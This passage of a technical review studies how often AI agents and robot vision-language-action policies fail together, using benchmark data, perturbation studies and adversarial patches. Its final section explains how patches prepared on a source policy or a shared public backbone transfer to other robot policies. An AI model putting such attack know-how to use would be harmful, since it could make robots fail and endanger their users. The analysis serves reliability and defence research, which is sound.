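The gap is far wider for all ten models together. If they failed independently, their failure rates imply that all ten would fail on an expected 0.14 tasks. They all failed on 15, about a hundred times as many. Independence also implies 0.02 tasks that all ten solve, and there were eight. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts this excess of shared failures and shared successes when some tasks are much harder than others.

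### The eight sitting tasks

More than half of the fifteen common failures were sitting tasks, in which the model must find a sofa or a toilet in a simulated house, walk up to it and sit down. These tasks come from a benchmark in *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) that tests whether a model can direct a human body. Every half second the model picks a movement, such as stepping, turning by a given angle or sitting down to a given height. A separate program turns the choice into full-body motion. Walls and furniture can block the body, but it cannot lose its balance. In the original benchmark, sitting succeeds only if the hips touch the right piece of furniture and the model recognises that it has finished.

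In VirtualHome, where sitting is just a command, the ten models solved the three sitting tasks in 27 of 30 attempts. In HumanCLAW, they failed all 80 attempts at sitting. They found the seat at least 39 times, came within 20 centimetres of it at least 26 times, and at least 22 times they also gave the command to sit.

The models got stuck at different stages. Fable never found a seat, while in seven of its eight attempts Gemini 4 reached one and tried to sit down. Switching from Fable to Gemini 4 would have brought the body much closer to the furniture, but no model could complete the task.

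### Harness, checker and budget

When ten models from five developers all score zero, the test itself may be at fault, because an error in the harness or the checker would affect every model.

The checker's verdicts are hard to verify. On one couch task, Gemini 4 and DeepSeek each gave the command to sit, reported that they were seated, and then stopped. The checker rejected both attempts, and its records don't show which pose or contact condition they missed.

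The sitting tasks are possible in their original setting. Siyao and colleagues tested nine mostly older models on 597 sitting episodes. Gemini 3.1 succeeded in 16.8% of them, and the average for the nine was about 4%. At that rate, 80 attempts would produce about three successes, so a score of zero is lower than expected but not implausible.

The harness is a more likely explanation. The original harness includes a verifier, a second prompt that checks each proposed movement and can replace it, for instance if the body is about to sit from a bad position. It also makes the model state an aim for the next few seconds before choosing a movement. In a trial with Gemma 4 31B, removing either part cut sitting success from 18.9% to zero. The model hardly ever reached its target without the verifier, whereas it reached the target as often as before without the intermediate aim but still never managed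 to sit. The arena's harness deliberately has no verification step, which might be enough to make a hard task impossible for every model.

The limited budget may have contributed to the other seven common failures. Each model had eight rounds of code and 120 steps per household chore, and all eleven of Astra's failures on these chores, including the four that no model solved, ended when the budget ran out. More time might not have helped, though. In one of the four, cleaning a spoon, Gemini 4 had met one of three conditions by step 16 and made no further progress in the remaining 104 steps. DeepSeek also finished with one of the three conditions met.

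One of the two science experiments was to determine whether an unknown substance conducts electricity. Gemini 4 reached a score of 83 before the attempt failed outright, without any error in its code. DeepSeek reached only 10. The remaining task was to walk up to a television.

An interface quirk can mislead two models without making both fail. One ALFRED task required a clean bar of soap in the bathtub, but the simulator treats the tub and its basin as separate places and accepts only the basin. DeepSeek put the soap in the tub and failed. Gemini 3.8 made the same mistake but moved the soap after feedback showed that the goal was still incomplete. Gemini made better use of the feedback, so it could have completed the task as a backup to DeepSeek.

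The published records aren't enough to determine how many of the sitting failures the harness caused. The most cautious approach is to drop all eight tasks. Astra and Gemini 4 then fail together on 12 of the remaining 149 tasks, compared with 6.0 expected if their failures were independent, so the dependence ratio only falls from 2.2 to 2.0. Phi falls to about 0.25. All ten models fail together on seven tasks, compared with 0.07 expected.

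### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The calculation so far uses one failure rate per model across all tasks, from switching on a lamp to breeding plants. Some of the overlap must come from mixing easy and hard tasks. In HumanCLAW, Astra failed on 10 of 13 tasks and Gemini 4 failed on 11. If their failures were independent, we would still expect both to fail on about 8.5 of the 13, nearly as many as the first calculation predicted for all 157 tasks.

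A fairer baseline gives each model a separate failure rate for each benchmark. A finer one gives each model a separate rate for each of the 56 task types within the benchmarks, such as heating an object or measuring a melting point. Both assume that the models fail independently within each benchmark or task type.

| Tasks that all the models fail | Astra and Gemini 4 | All ten | Astra and Gemini 4, no sitting | All ten, no sitting |
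|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 20 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Expected, one rate per model | 9.3 | 0.14 | 6.0 | 0.07 |
| Expected, a rate for each benchmark | 13.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Expected, a rate for each type of task | 17.5 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 2.8 |

Task type accounts for most of the overlap between Astra's and Gemini 4's failures, because the two models find the same kinds of task hard. Without the sitting tasks, they would be expected to fail 9.5 tasks together and they failed 12, a difference small enough to be chance. The whole group failed seven tasks in common against an expected 2.8, which is harder to attribute to chance, so some individual tasks seem to be hard for every model even compared with others of their type.

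The last row makes the baseline look somewhat more accurate than it is. Many of the 56 types contain only one or two tasks, and when a model fails every task of a type, the expected number of joint failures for that type must equal the actual number. This is the case for 11 of the pair's 20 joint failures, namely the eight sitting tasks and three science experiments. Jo, Garg and Raghavan described this problem, in which a flexible enough baseline can make any set of results look independent.

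A backup model might be useful for ordinary household chores, where Astra and Gemini 4 often succeed on different tasks. For tasks that involve sitting down, buying a second model from this group would be a waste of money.

### What each further model adds

The gains from adding models shrink quickly, far more quickly than they would under independence.

| Models | Tasks solved by at least one | Unsolved | Unsolved, if independent |
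|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 126 | 31 | 31 |
| Astra and Gemini 4 | 137 | 20 | 9.3 |
| Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable | 140 | 17 | 3.4 |
| All ten | 142 | 15 | 0.14 |

Each model leaves fewer tasks for the next one to solve, so the number of newly solved tasks would fall even if the models failed independently. But independence doesn't predict that the success rate on the leftover tasks would fall too. Gemini 4 solved 35% of the tasks that Astra had failed. Fable solved only 15% of the tasks still unsolved, although it solved 64% of the whole set. The remaining seven models together solved two of the last 17 tasks. Seven independent models with the same overall success rates would have solved about 96% of them.

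Each added model solves the easiest of the remaining tasks, so more and more of those left have a difficulty close to 1. After three models have failed a task, the buyer should probably try something other than a fourth model of the same general kind.

Adding models also uses a lot of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Astra's failed attempts used about five times as many tokens as its successful ones, and the eight sitting tasks accounted for 64% of the tokens used in failed attempts. A system that passed every failure through ten models in turn would use the most tokens on the tasks where extra attempts would help least.

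These totals assume that something always recognises the successful attempt. Majority agreement could not fill that role well. Only one or two models succeeded on 39 tasks, and three or more succeeded on 103, so a rule that required most of the ten to succeed would score at most 103, well below the 126 that Astra solved alone. Also, nobody knew before the test that Astra and Gemini 4 would make the best pair.

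### The manipulation tasks

The arena has a second set, of 182 tasks, that are closer to a robot arm's work, such as stacking blocks, opening drawers and plugging in a charger. The models still work through supplied functions, but now have to use them to grasp, move and release objects. Opus 5.5 completed the most tasks, with 87, followed by Gemini 4 with 80 and Astra with 76.

Huang and colleagues report how many tasks each model completed in each of 13 benchmarks, but not how many failures the models shared. The counts still imply a minimum. In RoboCasa, for example, the ten models had three successes in total on ten tasks, so at least seven tasks had no successes. Adding the minimums for all the benchmarks shows that every model failed at least 20 of the 182 tasks in common. If each model's failure rate were constant across the set and the models failed independently, the expected number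 would be about 9.

That looks like the planning result, but the evidence is weaker. If the models failed independently, with a separate failure rate for each benchmark, we would expect about 34 common failures. The true number could be anywhere from 20 to 84, so the overlap may only reflect that the models have trouble with the same benchmarks.

The test conditions also differed between models. On sequences of block-moving tasks, the three models tested last, which include Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, had at least twice as many rounds as the others. Nine of Fable's results are missing and count as failures. Results from single attempts are also noisy. Fable solved none of the ten RoboCasa tasks in the main evaluation but opened a drawer in an extra run on that benchmark.

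Some differences between the models may still be useful. Opus 5.5 solved 23 of 50 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin benchmark, and Gemini 4 solved 14. In another benchmark, RLBench, Gemini 4 solved eight of ten tasks and Opus 5.5 solved three. Using the better of the two models on each benchmark would have solved 97 tasks, ten more than using Opus 5.5 alone. A buyer could exploit such differences by assigning each kind of job to the model that does it better, without having to detect a failure first.

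Measuring how much the models' failures overlap requires each model's result on each task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench* page lists these results for 11 older models on 969 simulated tasks, with about 7% of the entries missing. Some of those tasks also have a success rate of zero, including one that involves putting a pan with an apple in it into the fridge.

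## Robot action policies under the same disturbances

The models in the Embodied Agent Arena acted by calling ready-made functions. Action policies output movements directly, so they can also fail through imprecise movement, for example by closing the gripper a centimetre too far to the left. Most comparisons of such policies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out 40 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its four suites of ten tasks cover different layouts (Spatial), objects (Object), goals (Goal) and longer sequences (Long). Many policies have a version trained for LIBERO, so researchers can run policies from different developers on the same tasks and starting positions.

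### What different developers have in common

Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, tested five VLAs, which have the following parts.

| Policy | Pretrained vision and language models | Action output |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | PaliGemma, with the image encoder SigLIP | relative movements, up to 50 at a time |
| GR00T N1.7 | Qwen3-VL | relative movements, 16 at a time |
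| τ0-VLA | Qwen3.5-VL | relative movements, 10 at a time |
| OpenVLA | the image encoders SigLIP and DINOv2, with Llama 2 | relative movements, one at a time |
| X-VLA | Florence-2 | absolute targets, 30 at a time |

A relative movement is a displacement, such as two centimetres forward. An absolute target is a position that the gripper should reach.

Policies from different vendors still share some of these parts. π0.5 and OpenVLA both contain SigLIP, and GR00T and τ0-VLA are built on different generations of Qwen. The policies' robot data also overlap. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reports that OpenVLA was trained on nearly a million demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many laboratories. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was trained on a larger collection that includes Open X-Embodiment.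 Another policy, RDT-1B, uses SigLIP and was trained on 46 robot datasets. All five policies in the table were trained further on LIBERO's demonstrations before the tests.

### Three policies in the same 380 episodes

Without any disturbance, policies from different developers fail almost independently on LIBERO. *PACE-Bench* (Ly and Le, 2026) ran three VLAs on the same 380 episodes. π0.5 failed in 10, UniVLA in 35 and OpenVLA in 110. For each pair, the paper also reports how many episodes only one policy completed, which is enough to calculate how often both failed. For example, π0.5 completed 31 of the 35 episodes in which UniVLA failed, so both failed in four.

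| Pair | Both fail | Expected if independent | Expected if independent within each suite | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 and UniVLA | 4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| UniVLA and OpenVLA | 13 | 10.1 | 12.7 | 0.06 |
| π0.5 and OpenVLA | 3 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 0.00 |

Only π0.5 and UniVLA show signs of failing together, and the evidence is weak. They would share four or more failures about 3% of the time even if they failed independently within each suite, and they are the most striking of three pairs. OpenVLA completed seven of the ten episodes that π0.5 failed, which is close to its overall success rate of 71%. So OpenVLA would have been a good backup here despite being much weaker, at least if it could start each task afresh.

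These overlaps are far smaller than those of the image and language models in the earlier sections. This is probably because the policies had been trained on these same tasks, so few episodes were hard for all of them, and most of the remaining failures were slips that depended on each policy's own movements. The policies also tended to fail at different stages. In 32 of its 110 failures, OpenVLA never properly approached or touched the object, but π0.5 had no failures of this kind.

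The test setup may also have lowered the measured overlap in failures. Hwang and colleagues found that OpenVLA's score on the Spatial suite ranged from 68% to 88% depending on the simulator's version and how it drew random scenes. Ly and Le measured 77%, so some of OpenVLA's failures may come from the simulator settings. Failures caused by only one policy's setup make a pair of policies look more independent than they are. In any case, a buyer mainly needs a backup that works in conditions the developers didn't train for.

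### Cameras, lighting, layout and wording

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, none designed to deceive a particular policy. Moving the camera lowered the success rates of several early policies the most. On the *LIBERO-Plus* leaderboard, OpenVLA succeeds in 0.8% of the scenes with the camera moved, NORA in 2.2% and WorldVLA in 0.1%. Even if no two policies succeeded in the same scene, all three must have failed together in at least 96.9% of these scenes.

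Newer policies handle these disturbances better. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on the same variants and on a separate set of reworded instructions. Each policy succeeded in 96% to 98% of the unchanged tasks. The table gives the average for all six and the results for the three whose tests followed the official procedure most closely. FastWAM is a world-action model, which also learns to predict video.

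| What changes | Average of six policies | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| camera | 58% | 71% | 64% | 45% |
| the robot's starting state | 60% | 75% | 38% | 72% |
| wording | 71% | 71% | 74% | 51% |
| object layout | 80% | 86% | 75% | 79% |
| image noise | 82% | 87% | 84% | 67% |
| background | 88% | 96% | 94% | 67% |
| lighting | 95% | 97% | 95% | 94% |

Lighting changes hardly affect any of the six policies, so a second policy would help little there. Camera changes hurt all of them. The policies differ most when the starting state changes, with GR00T failing in most of these scenes and FastWAM in just over a quarter. A new background mainly affects FastWAM and, to a lesser extent, another world-action model.

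A single score for camera changes also doesn't show which camera moved. When Hwang and colleagues turned the external camera by 10°, X-VLA's successes fell from 116 to 10 of 120. Turning the wrist camera by the same angle left X-VLA with 113 successes but cut π0.5's from 108 to 63.

Averages like these don't show whether two policies fail in the same scenes. If their failure rates are p and q, the joint failure rate J can lie anywhere in the range

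max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p, q).

When the starting state is changed, π0.5 fails in 25% of scenes and GR00T in 62%. Given these published averages, GR00T could succeed in every scene where π0.5 fails, or in none of them. Two policies must fail in some of the same scenes only if their failure rates add up to more than 100%, as they did for the early policies when the camera was moved.

In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested whether a single policy's failures under different disturbances are independent. They ran each of six policies in the same 400 configurations, first with one disturbance at a time and then with all six disturbances at once. For five of the policies, failures under different disturbances occurred in the same configurations more often than expected if they were independent, so some configurations seem fragile in general.

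Combining disturbances also caused new failures. With all six applied together at the mildest level, 75% of the failures of one policy, VLA-JEPA, came in configurations where it had succeeded under each disturbance alone. A buyer who picks a backup by comparing scores for separate disturbances may therefore miss many of the failures that occur when the camera, lighting and wording change together. Sawada and Kasahara published the outcome of every run, so the same comparison could be made between policies.

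### Falling back on a demonstrated movement

Some changes make policies from different developers fail in the same way. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that a policy followed nearly the same path when researchers replaced, moved or removed the target object. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used the LIBERO-PRO benchmark to compare π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

The researchers first had to correct a fault in the benchmark's released code. When a test changed the instruction, the code scored the new task but still gave the policy the old instruction, so any policy that followed the instruction it received would fail. After the correction, a simple scripted program with access to the position of every object completed 90 of 100 tasks with a new target in the Object suite. This showed that most of the tasks were possible, but π0.5 completed only 11%.

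Exchanging the positions of objects lowered success rates the most. Averaged over the four suites, π0.5's success rate fell from 96% to 27% and GR00T's from 93% to 1%. These rates are low enough that the averages alone show the two policies failed together in at least 72% of the rearranged scenes, and that GR00T succeeded in at most about one in 80 of the scenes where π0.5 failed.

To find out what the policies did instead, annotators watched both attempt the same 381 changed tasks. π0.5 repeated a movement from its training demonstrations in 69% of them, usually the one for the original task and sometimes one for a different task. GR00T did so in 73%. Given these totals, both policies must have repeated a demonstrated movement in at least 162 of the 381 tasks. If they did so independently, the expected overlap would be about 193 tasks, so the totals don't show whether the actual overlap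 is larger or smaller than chance.

These results are more informative about whether one policy could back up the other. π0.5 failed to do what the changed task required in 280 cases, while GR00T did it, at least approximately, in only 52 cases overall. GR00T could therefore have rescued at most 19% of π0.5's failures, and both must have failed in at least 228 cases.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues does allow a case-by-case comparison. While each policy worked on one task, they replaced its internal representation of the scene and instruction with one from another task, and recorded whether the arm moved towards the other task's object. Of 50 pairs of tasks, 21 never produced this movement in π0.5 and 19 never did in GR00T. Fourteen pairs never produced it in either, compared with eight expected by chance. The two networks therefore tend to respond alike to the same pairs of tasks,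 although the positions of the objects may explain part of the overlap and the experiment didn't count failures.

They do so even though their action-generating components have nothing in common, which suggests that the cause is the training data. In LIBERO's demonstrations, each instruction nearly always goes with one kind of movement. A policy can therefore match the demonstrations by producing the movement associated with the instruction, without locating the named object. This fits the data as well as locating the object does, so training does not favor the correct solution.

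The policy still uses its camera to carry out the movement. When Chen and colleagues shifted an object by 10 cm, π0.5 usually followed it. When they put another object in the target's usual place and shifted that object, π0.5 picked up the wrong object in all nine trials. A monitor that looks for hesitant or jerky motion would probably miss this failure.

More demonstrations of the same kind didn't help. Training on anywhere from a quarter to all of the original data left success on rearranged scenes and changed tasks at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks. In a controlled comparison, the researchers added mirrored scenes, in which the same instruction requires a different movement, and trained π0.5 on each scene together with its mirror image. Its success on rearranged scenes rose from 36% to 59%.

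A repeat of the test on a real arm used the same total of 400 demonstrations in each condition. A policy trained on a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. Spreading the demonstrations over four layouts raised the number to 30, and training on the layouts in pairs raised it to 35. A buyer who gives two vendors the same narrow set of demonstrations may well get two policies with the same weakness. Varying the layouts would be a better first step than hiring a second vendor.

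### Relative and absolute movements

Policies can perform very differently after a change to the robot itself. Hwang and colleagues simulated several such changes, and the table shows how many of 120 episodes each policy completed.

| Setup | X-VLA | π0.5 | OpenVLA | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original robot | 116 | 108 | 96 | 113 | 116 |
| base turned by 15° | 114 | 25 | 18 | 55 | 74 |
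| base turned by 15°, commands corrected | – | 110 | 87 | 113 | 114 |
| controller at half strength | 117 | 23 | 82 | 104 | 115 |
| different arm | 106 | 88 | 37 | 99 | 98 |
| OnRobot 2FG7 gripper | 3 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Robotiq Hand-E gripper | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 4 |

Turning the robot's base barely affects X-VLA but badly degrades the performance of the other four policies. Those four output relative movements, which the robot executes in its own frame of reference. If that frame has turned by 15°, "forward" points 15° to one side, and a 10 cm movement ends 2.6 cm from where it should. These errors add up over several movements before the policy receives a new image and can react. X-VLA instead outputs the position the gripper should reach, and the controller keeps moving the arm until it gets there.

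X-VLA also has a different backbone from the others, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the action output made the difference. The corrected commands are better evidence. Hwang and colleagues made six small test movements with the turned robot, measured where the gripper went, and calculated how to convert each command so that it had its original effect. Without retraining, this correction brought three of the four policies back to about their normal performance and the fourth, OpenVLA, most of the way.

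Requiring a backup to use the other form of output would be forced diversity, and here it meets the condition in the Littlewood–Miller model that the second method does well where the first does badly. X-VLA failed in only six episodes with the turned base, so it must have completed at least 89 of the 95 that π0.5 failed. GR00T comes from a different developer than π0.5 but has the same form of output, and it could have completed between 30 and 55 of them. All three ran with the same simulator version and the same way of setting up scenes, so these bounds are reasonable.

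Absolute targets can fail too, because they are correct only if the coordinates still refer to the same places. If a robot measured its targets from the turned base, a point 60 cm away would shift by almost 16 cm. A configuration error can have a similar effect. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, which covers widely used software for running these policies, tells users to check that the control mode (relative or absolute) matches the policy.

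Some of these failures have easier remedies than a second policy. The six test movements take far less work, provided that someone suspects the base has turned. Halving the controller's strength caused only π0.5 to fail badly, and it was carrying out 50 movements before taking a new observation. When it carried out 10 at a time, its successes rose from 23 to 109. A backup policy with a different output is most useful against errors of this kind that nobody has thought to check for.

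### One new gripper and two causes of failure

All five policies mostly failed with a new gripper. X-VLA, π0.5 and GR00T had 23 successes in total with the Hand-E gripper, so all three must have failed in at least 97 of the 120 episodes. The grippers were capable of the task, since each could lift the bowl when a script controlled the arm.

Hwang and colleagues found two flaws behind this complete overlap. In the simulator, they separated the gripper's appearance from its physical properties, so that a policy could receive images of the new gripper while controlling the old one, or the reverse. The next table shows the results for the 2FG7 on the Spatial suite.

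| Successes in 100 episodes | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new appearance, old physics | 0 | 2 | 72 | 49 |
| old appearance, new physics | 43 | 35 | 29 | 9 |
| both new | 0 | 1 | 16 | 13 |

When the gripper is replaced, X-VLA and π0.5 fail mostly because the wrist camera image looks different. GR00T and τ0-VLA cope better with the changed image but have more trouble with the new gripper's length and shape. If only the appearance changed, for example because of a cover on the gripper, GR00T would complete at least 70 of the 98 episodes that π0.5 fails. Replacing the gripper changes both its appearance and its geometry, so each policy faces a change it can't handle, and the diversity between the policies doesn't help.

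The two causes also need different repairs. Painting the old gripper into the camera image raised X-VLA's successes with the 2FG7 from 0 to 39 of 100, but GR00T's only from 17 to 22. Moving the wrist camera closer to the gripper's fingers and adjusting two related settings raised GR00T's successes to 65, but X-VLA's only to 14. With another gripper, the PGC-50-35, GR00T did better with the painted image, so knowing the policy isn't enough to choose the repair.

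### Four policies on a low-cost arm

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) compared four policies on a real SO-101, an inexpensive robot arm. Three were VLAs (π0.5, SmolVLA and Wall-X). The fourth, ACT, learns from demonstrations alone and has no language model. All four trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task and then made 20 attempts at each task.

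| Successes in 20 attempts | ACT | SmolVLA | Wall-X | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move a pen | 15 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| sort blocks by colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| pack several snacks | 2 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| put a pen in a holder | 10 | 9 | 16 | 13 |
| recoveries from a mistake, all tasks | 2 of 31 | 1 of 31 | 8 of 39 | 8 of 26 |

The policies fail in similar ways. For every policy, unstable grasps and repeating the same actions without progress each occurred in more than 90% of failed attempts. ACT shows both problems as often as the VLAs, so a shared backbone can't be the whole explanation. The arm is a likelier common cause, because its imprecise motors and the play in its joints would affect any policy run on it. The shared demonstrations may contribute too. But because these labels apply to nearly every failure, they are little help in distinguishing one policy from another.

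The policies do differ in how often they recover from their own mistakes. π0.5 recovered from 31% of its mistakes and Wall-X from 21%, compared with 6% for ACT and 3% for SmolVLA. Most of the recoveries came in the packing task, where π0.5 recovered six times in 12 opportunities and Wall-X five times in 17. In colour sorting, the four policies together recovered once in 39 opportunities. Taking over after another policy's mistake is a different skill, which the section on switching covers.

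The attempts aren't paired, so we can't tell whether π0.5 would have succeeded in a particular attempt that Wall-X failed, but the averages per task limit how often both could fail together. Wall-X failed 49% of its attempts and π0.5 failed 44%, so both would fail 21% of the time if their failures were independent. Applying the bounds to each task separately gives a joint failure rate between 26% and 40%. If the measured rates are accurate, even the lower bound is above 21%, because both policies fail nearly all the sorting attempts. Wall-X would succeed in between 9% and 40% of the attempts that π0.5 fails, compared with 51% under independence. The measured rates are also uncertain, because there were only 20 attempts per task.

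If the two policies failed independently within each task, their joint failure rate would be 32%. The true rate may be higher, because scenes within one task also differ in difficulty. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLAs on the simple task of picking up an object and steered the tests towards scenes that resembled earlier failures. GR00T N1.6's success rate fell from 64% to 35%. If two policies have trouble in the same part of the workspace, they will fail together more often than their average failure rates for the task suggest.

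As in the Knight–Leveson experiment, the kinds of mistakes policies make don't show whether their failures coincide. *PhAIL* (2026), another benchmark on real robots, found that every policy failed most often by running out of time, while safety stops ended 12% of SmolVLA's episodes and none of ACT's. In *FailureSpot* (2026), π0 tended to repeat failed grasps, π0-FAST made large swinging motions and OpenVLA often came to a standstill. These differences matter for detecting failures, because a detector that waits for the arm to stop would miss a policy that keeps swinging. To find out whether policies fail together, researchers would have to put every object back in the same place before the second policy tries.

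## Adversarial patches that work on several robot policies

An adversarial patch is a small image, printed as a sticker or added to the camera's picture, with a pattern that makes a neural network misread the scene. A person would see a patterned square and still recognise the mug beside it. Unlike a turned camera or a new gripper, a patch is aimed at a particular policy. The patches in the studies below mostly cover 5% to 7% of the picture, and each is meant to work on many tasks.

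Attackers usually prepare a patch against one model, called the source. The patch transfers if it also disturbs models that the attacker didn't use to prepare it. If a robot's main policy and its backup use the same camera, a patch that transfers between them can make both fail.

A patch with any pattern may harm a policy by covering something useful in the image. Most of the studies therefore also test a patch of random noise, and only the harm beyond what the noise patch causes is due to the adversarial pattern.

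### From one policy to another

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, used OpenVLA as the source policy and tested the patches on LIBERO's simulated tasks. The other policies were two forms of OpenVLA-OFT, which is OpenVLA adapted with a better training recipe, and π0, which differs from OpenVLA in its backbone, training data and action output. One form of OpenVLA-OFT is a single model for all four LIBERO suites, and the other is a set of four models, one per suite.

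| Success rate | No patch | Patch prepared on simulated images | Patch prepared on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (source) | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patch made from simulated images reduced the source policy's successes by 99%, those of the two related policies by 94% and 55%, and π0's by only 7%. The study reports no noise patch result for π0, so some of π0's loss may come from the patch covering part of the image.

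Shared training data may matter as well as shared ancestry. The source model for that patch had been trained on the Long suite. The patch cut the success rate of the OpenVLA-OFT model for the same suite from 94% to 3%, while the models for the other suites still succeeded in 43% to 66% of attempts.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (*VLA-Hijack*, 2026) tested 12 models, one version each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA for each suite. They prepared the patch on OpenVLA's Spatial version. The table shows success rates, converted from the paper's failure rates and averaged over the versions.

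| Success rate | No patch | Noise patch | Prepared patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial (source) | 84% | 73% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, other three versions | 71% | 66% | 0.1% |
| UniVLA, four versions | 95% | 93% | 26% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 92% | 90% | 79% |

The patch transferred almost completely within OpenVLA, strongly but unevenly to UniVLA, and weakly to CronusVLA. UniVLA's Object version never succeeded with the patch in view, but its Goal version succeeded 75% of the time. CronusVLA uses several camera frames at once and outputs continuous movements, either of which might help explain its resistance.

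Patches also transferred in the other direction. One prepared on UniVLA's Object version left OpenVLA with an average success rate of 4% and CronusVLA with 81%. The version a patch was prepared on isn't always the worst affected. A patch prepared on UniVLA's Goal version left that version with 36% success and the Object version with none.

Whether a patch transfers depends on the patch as well as on the two policies. The best of the older patches that Fu and colleagues tested also stopped the source policy completely, but it left UniVLA with 82% success, while the new patch left it with 26%. A buyer who had used the older patches to test UniVLA as a backup for OpenVLA would have thought it fairly safe. The failure of existing patches to transfer is therefore only weak evidence that future patches will fail too.

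### Patches prepared on a public backbone

OpenVLA and UniVLA come from different research groups, but both descend from the same public vision-language model, Prismatic-7B. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, prepared patches on Prismatic-7B without access to any robot policy. The patches cut OpenVLA's success rate from 69% to 33% and UniVLA's from 93% to 46%. Prismatic-7B doesn't control a robot, so it has no success rate to compare with these.

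A noise patch alone lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 49% and UniVLA's to 68%, so more than half of each drop came from covering part of the picture. Pang and colleagues put their patches in random places, so the patches could hide objects. Lu, Yu and colleagues kept patches away from the objects, and in their tests noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by only about five percentage points.

The researchers then prepared patches on two other public models and tried them on OpenVLA too.

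| Patch prepared on | What the model shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | the whole backbone | 33% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | the language model, Llama 2 | 44% |
| PaliGemma-3B | part of the image encoder, SigLIP | 49% |
| nothing (random noise) | – | 49% |

The patch from PaliGemma did no more harm than noise, so sharing SigLIP was not enough for transfer. The patch from LLaVA did slightly more harm, and the patch from the direct ancestor transferred most strongly. Shared components are therefore only a rough guide to whether a patch will transfer.

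Adversarial patches don't always transfer, even from a backbone model to the policy built on it. π0.5 is built on PaliGemma, yet it still succeeded 94% of the time against patches prepared on PaliGemma, about the same as with noise. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is because training changed much of the original backbone, and because π0.5 refines its movements over several steps, which may smooth out the disturbance. They did not test the two explanations separately.

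The refinement can't be sufficient protection by itself, because π0 works the same way and is still vulnerable. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) report that a patch prepared directly on π0 cut its average success from 92% to 21%. Pang and colleagues also found that a patch prepared on OpenVLA, which isn't an ancestor of π0.5, lowered π0.5's success to 83%, a larger drop than patches prepared on π0.5's own backbone caused.

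Patches transferred almost completely among policies that reuse a public image encoder. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prepared patches on such an encoder and tested them on FastWAM and other world-action models, using one patch for the LIBERO tasks and another for RoboTwin's two-armed tasks.

| Success rate | No patch | Noise patch | Prepared patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, LIBERO | 98% | 81% | 0% |
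| DreamWAM, two versions, LIBERO | 98% | 85% | 1% |
| FastWAM, RoboTwin | 91% | 79% | 0% |
| Motus, RoboTwin | 87% | 82% | 11% |

On a real SO-101 arm, with 50 attempts per condition, a patch lowered FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. The patch also changed the encoder's output outside the area it covered, which helps explain how such a small square can have this effect. About 79% of the change lay outside that area, compared with about 1% for noise. Any policy built on that encoder therefore receives a distorted description of the whole scene.

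### Joint failure rates under attack

The LIBERO results imply that the patch makes two policies fail together far more often. Without it, FastWAM and DreamWAM each fail in about 2% of episodes, so both fail in at most about 2%. With the patch, FastWAM always fails and DreamWAM nearly always does, so both fail in about 99%. The dependence ratio would not show this increase, because it is exactly 1 whenever one policy always fails.

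The Littlewood–Miller model shows why results from ordinary use are a poor guide to what happens under attack. Its joint failure rate is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one comes up. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply the same model to systems that detect intruders, with attacks in place of situations, and note that attackers control the mix of attacks. An attacker can therefore choose the situations that are hard for both versions, however rare those are in ordinary use.

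In the earlier picking example, where 1% of scenes are hard for both training methods, the two policies fail together in 0.35% of scenes. An attacker who could make every scene hard for both would raise that rate to 25%. A patch can raise it further because it creates scenes that ordinary testing never includes, and the measured failure rates don't apply to those scenes.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider how much extra work a second system makes for an attacker. If each of several servers has its own well-chosen password, guessing them all takes several times the effort. If every server has the same hidden defect, breaking into the rest takes almost no extra effort. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, found something similar for a motor controller with three encrypted channels. Giving each channel its own key could make an attack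 much harder, but it didn't make up for a serious weakness in the encryption. Retraining a robot policy with a new seed is probably closer to changing the key, while moving to an unrelated backbone is probably closer to changing the encryption.
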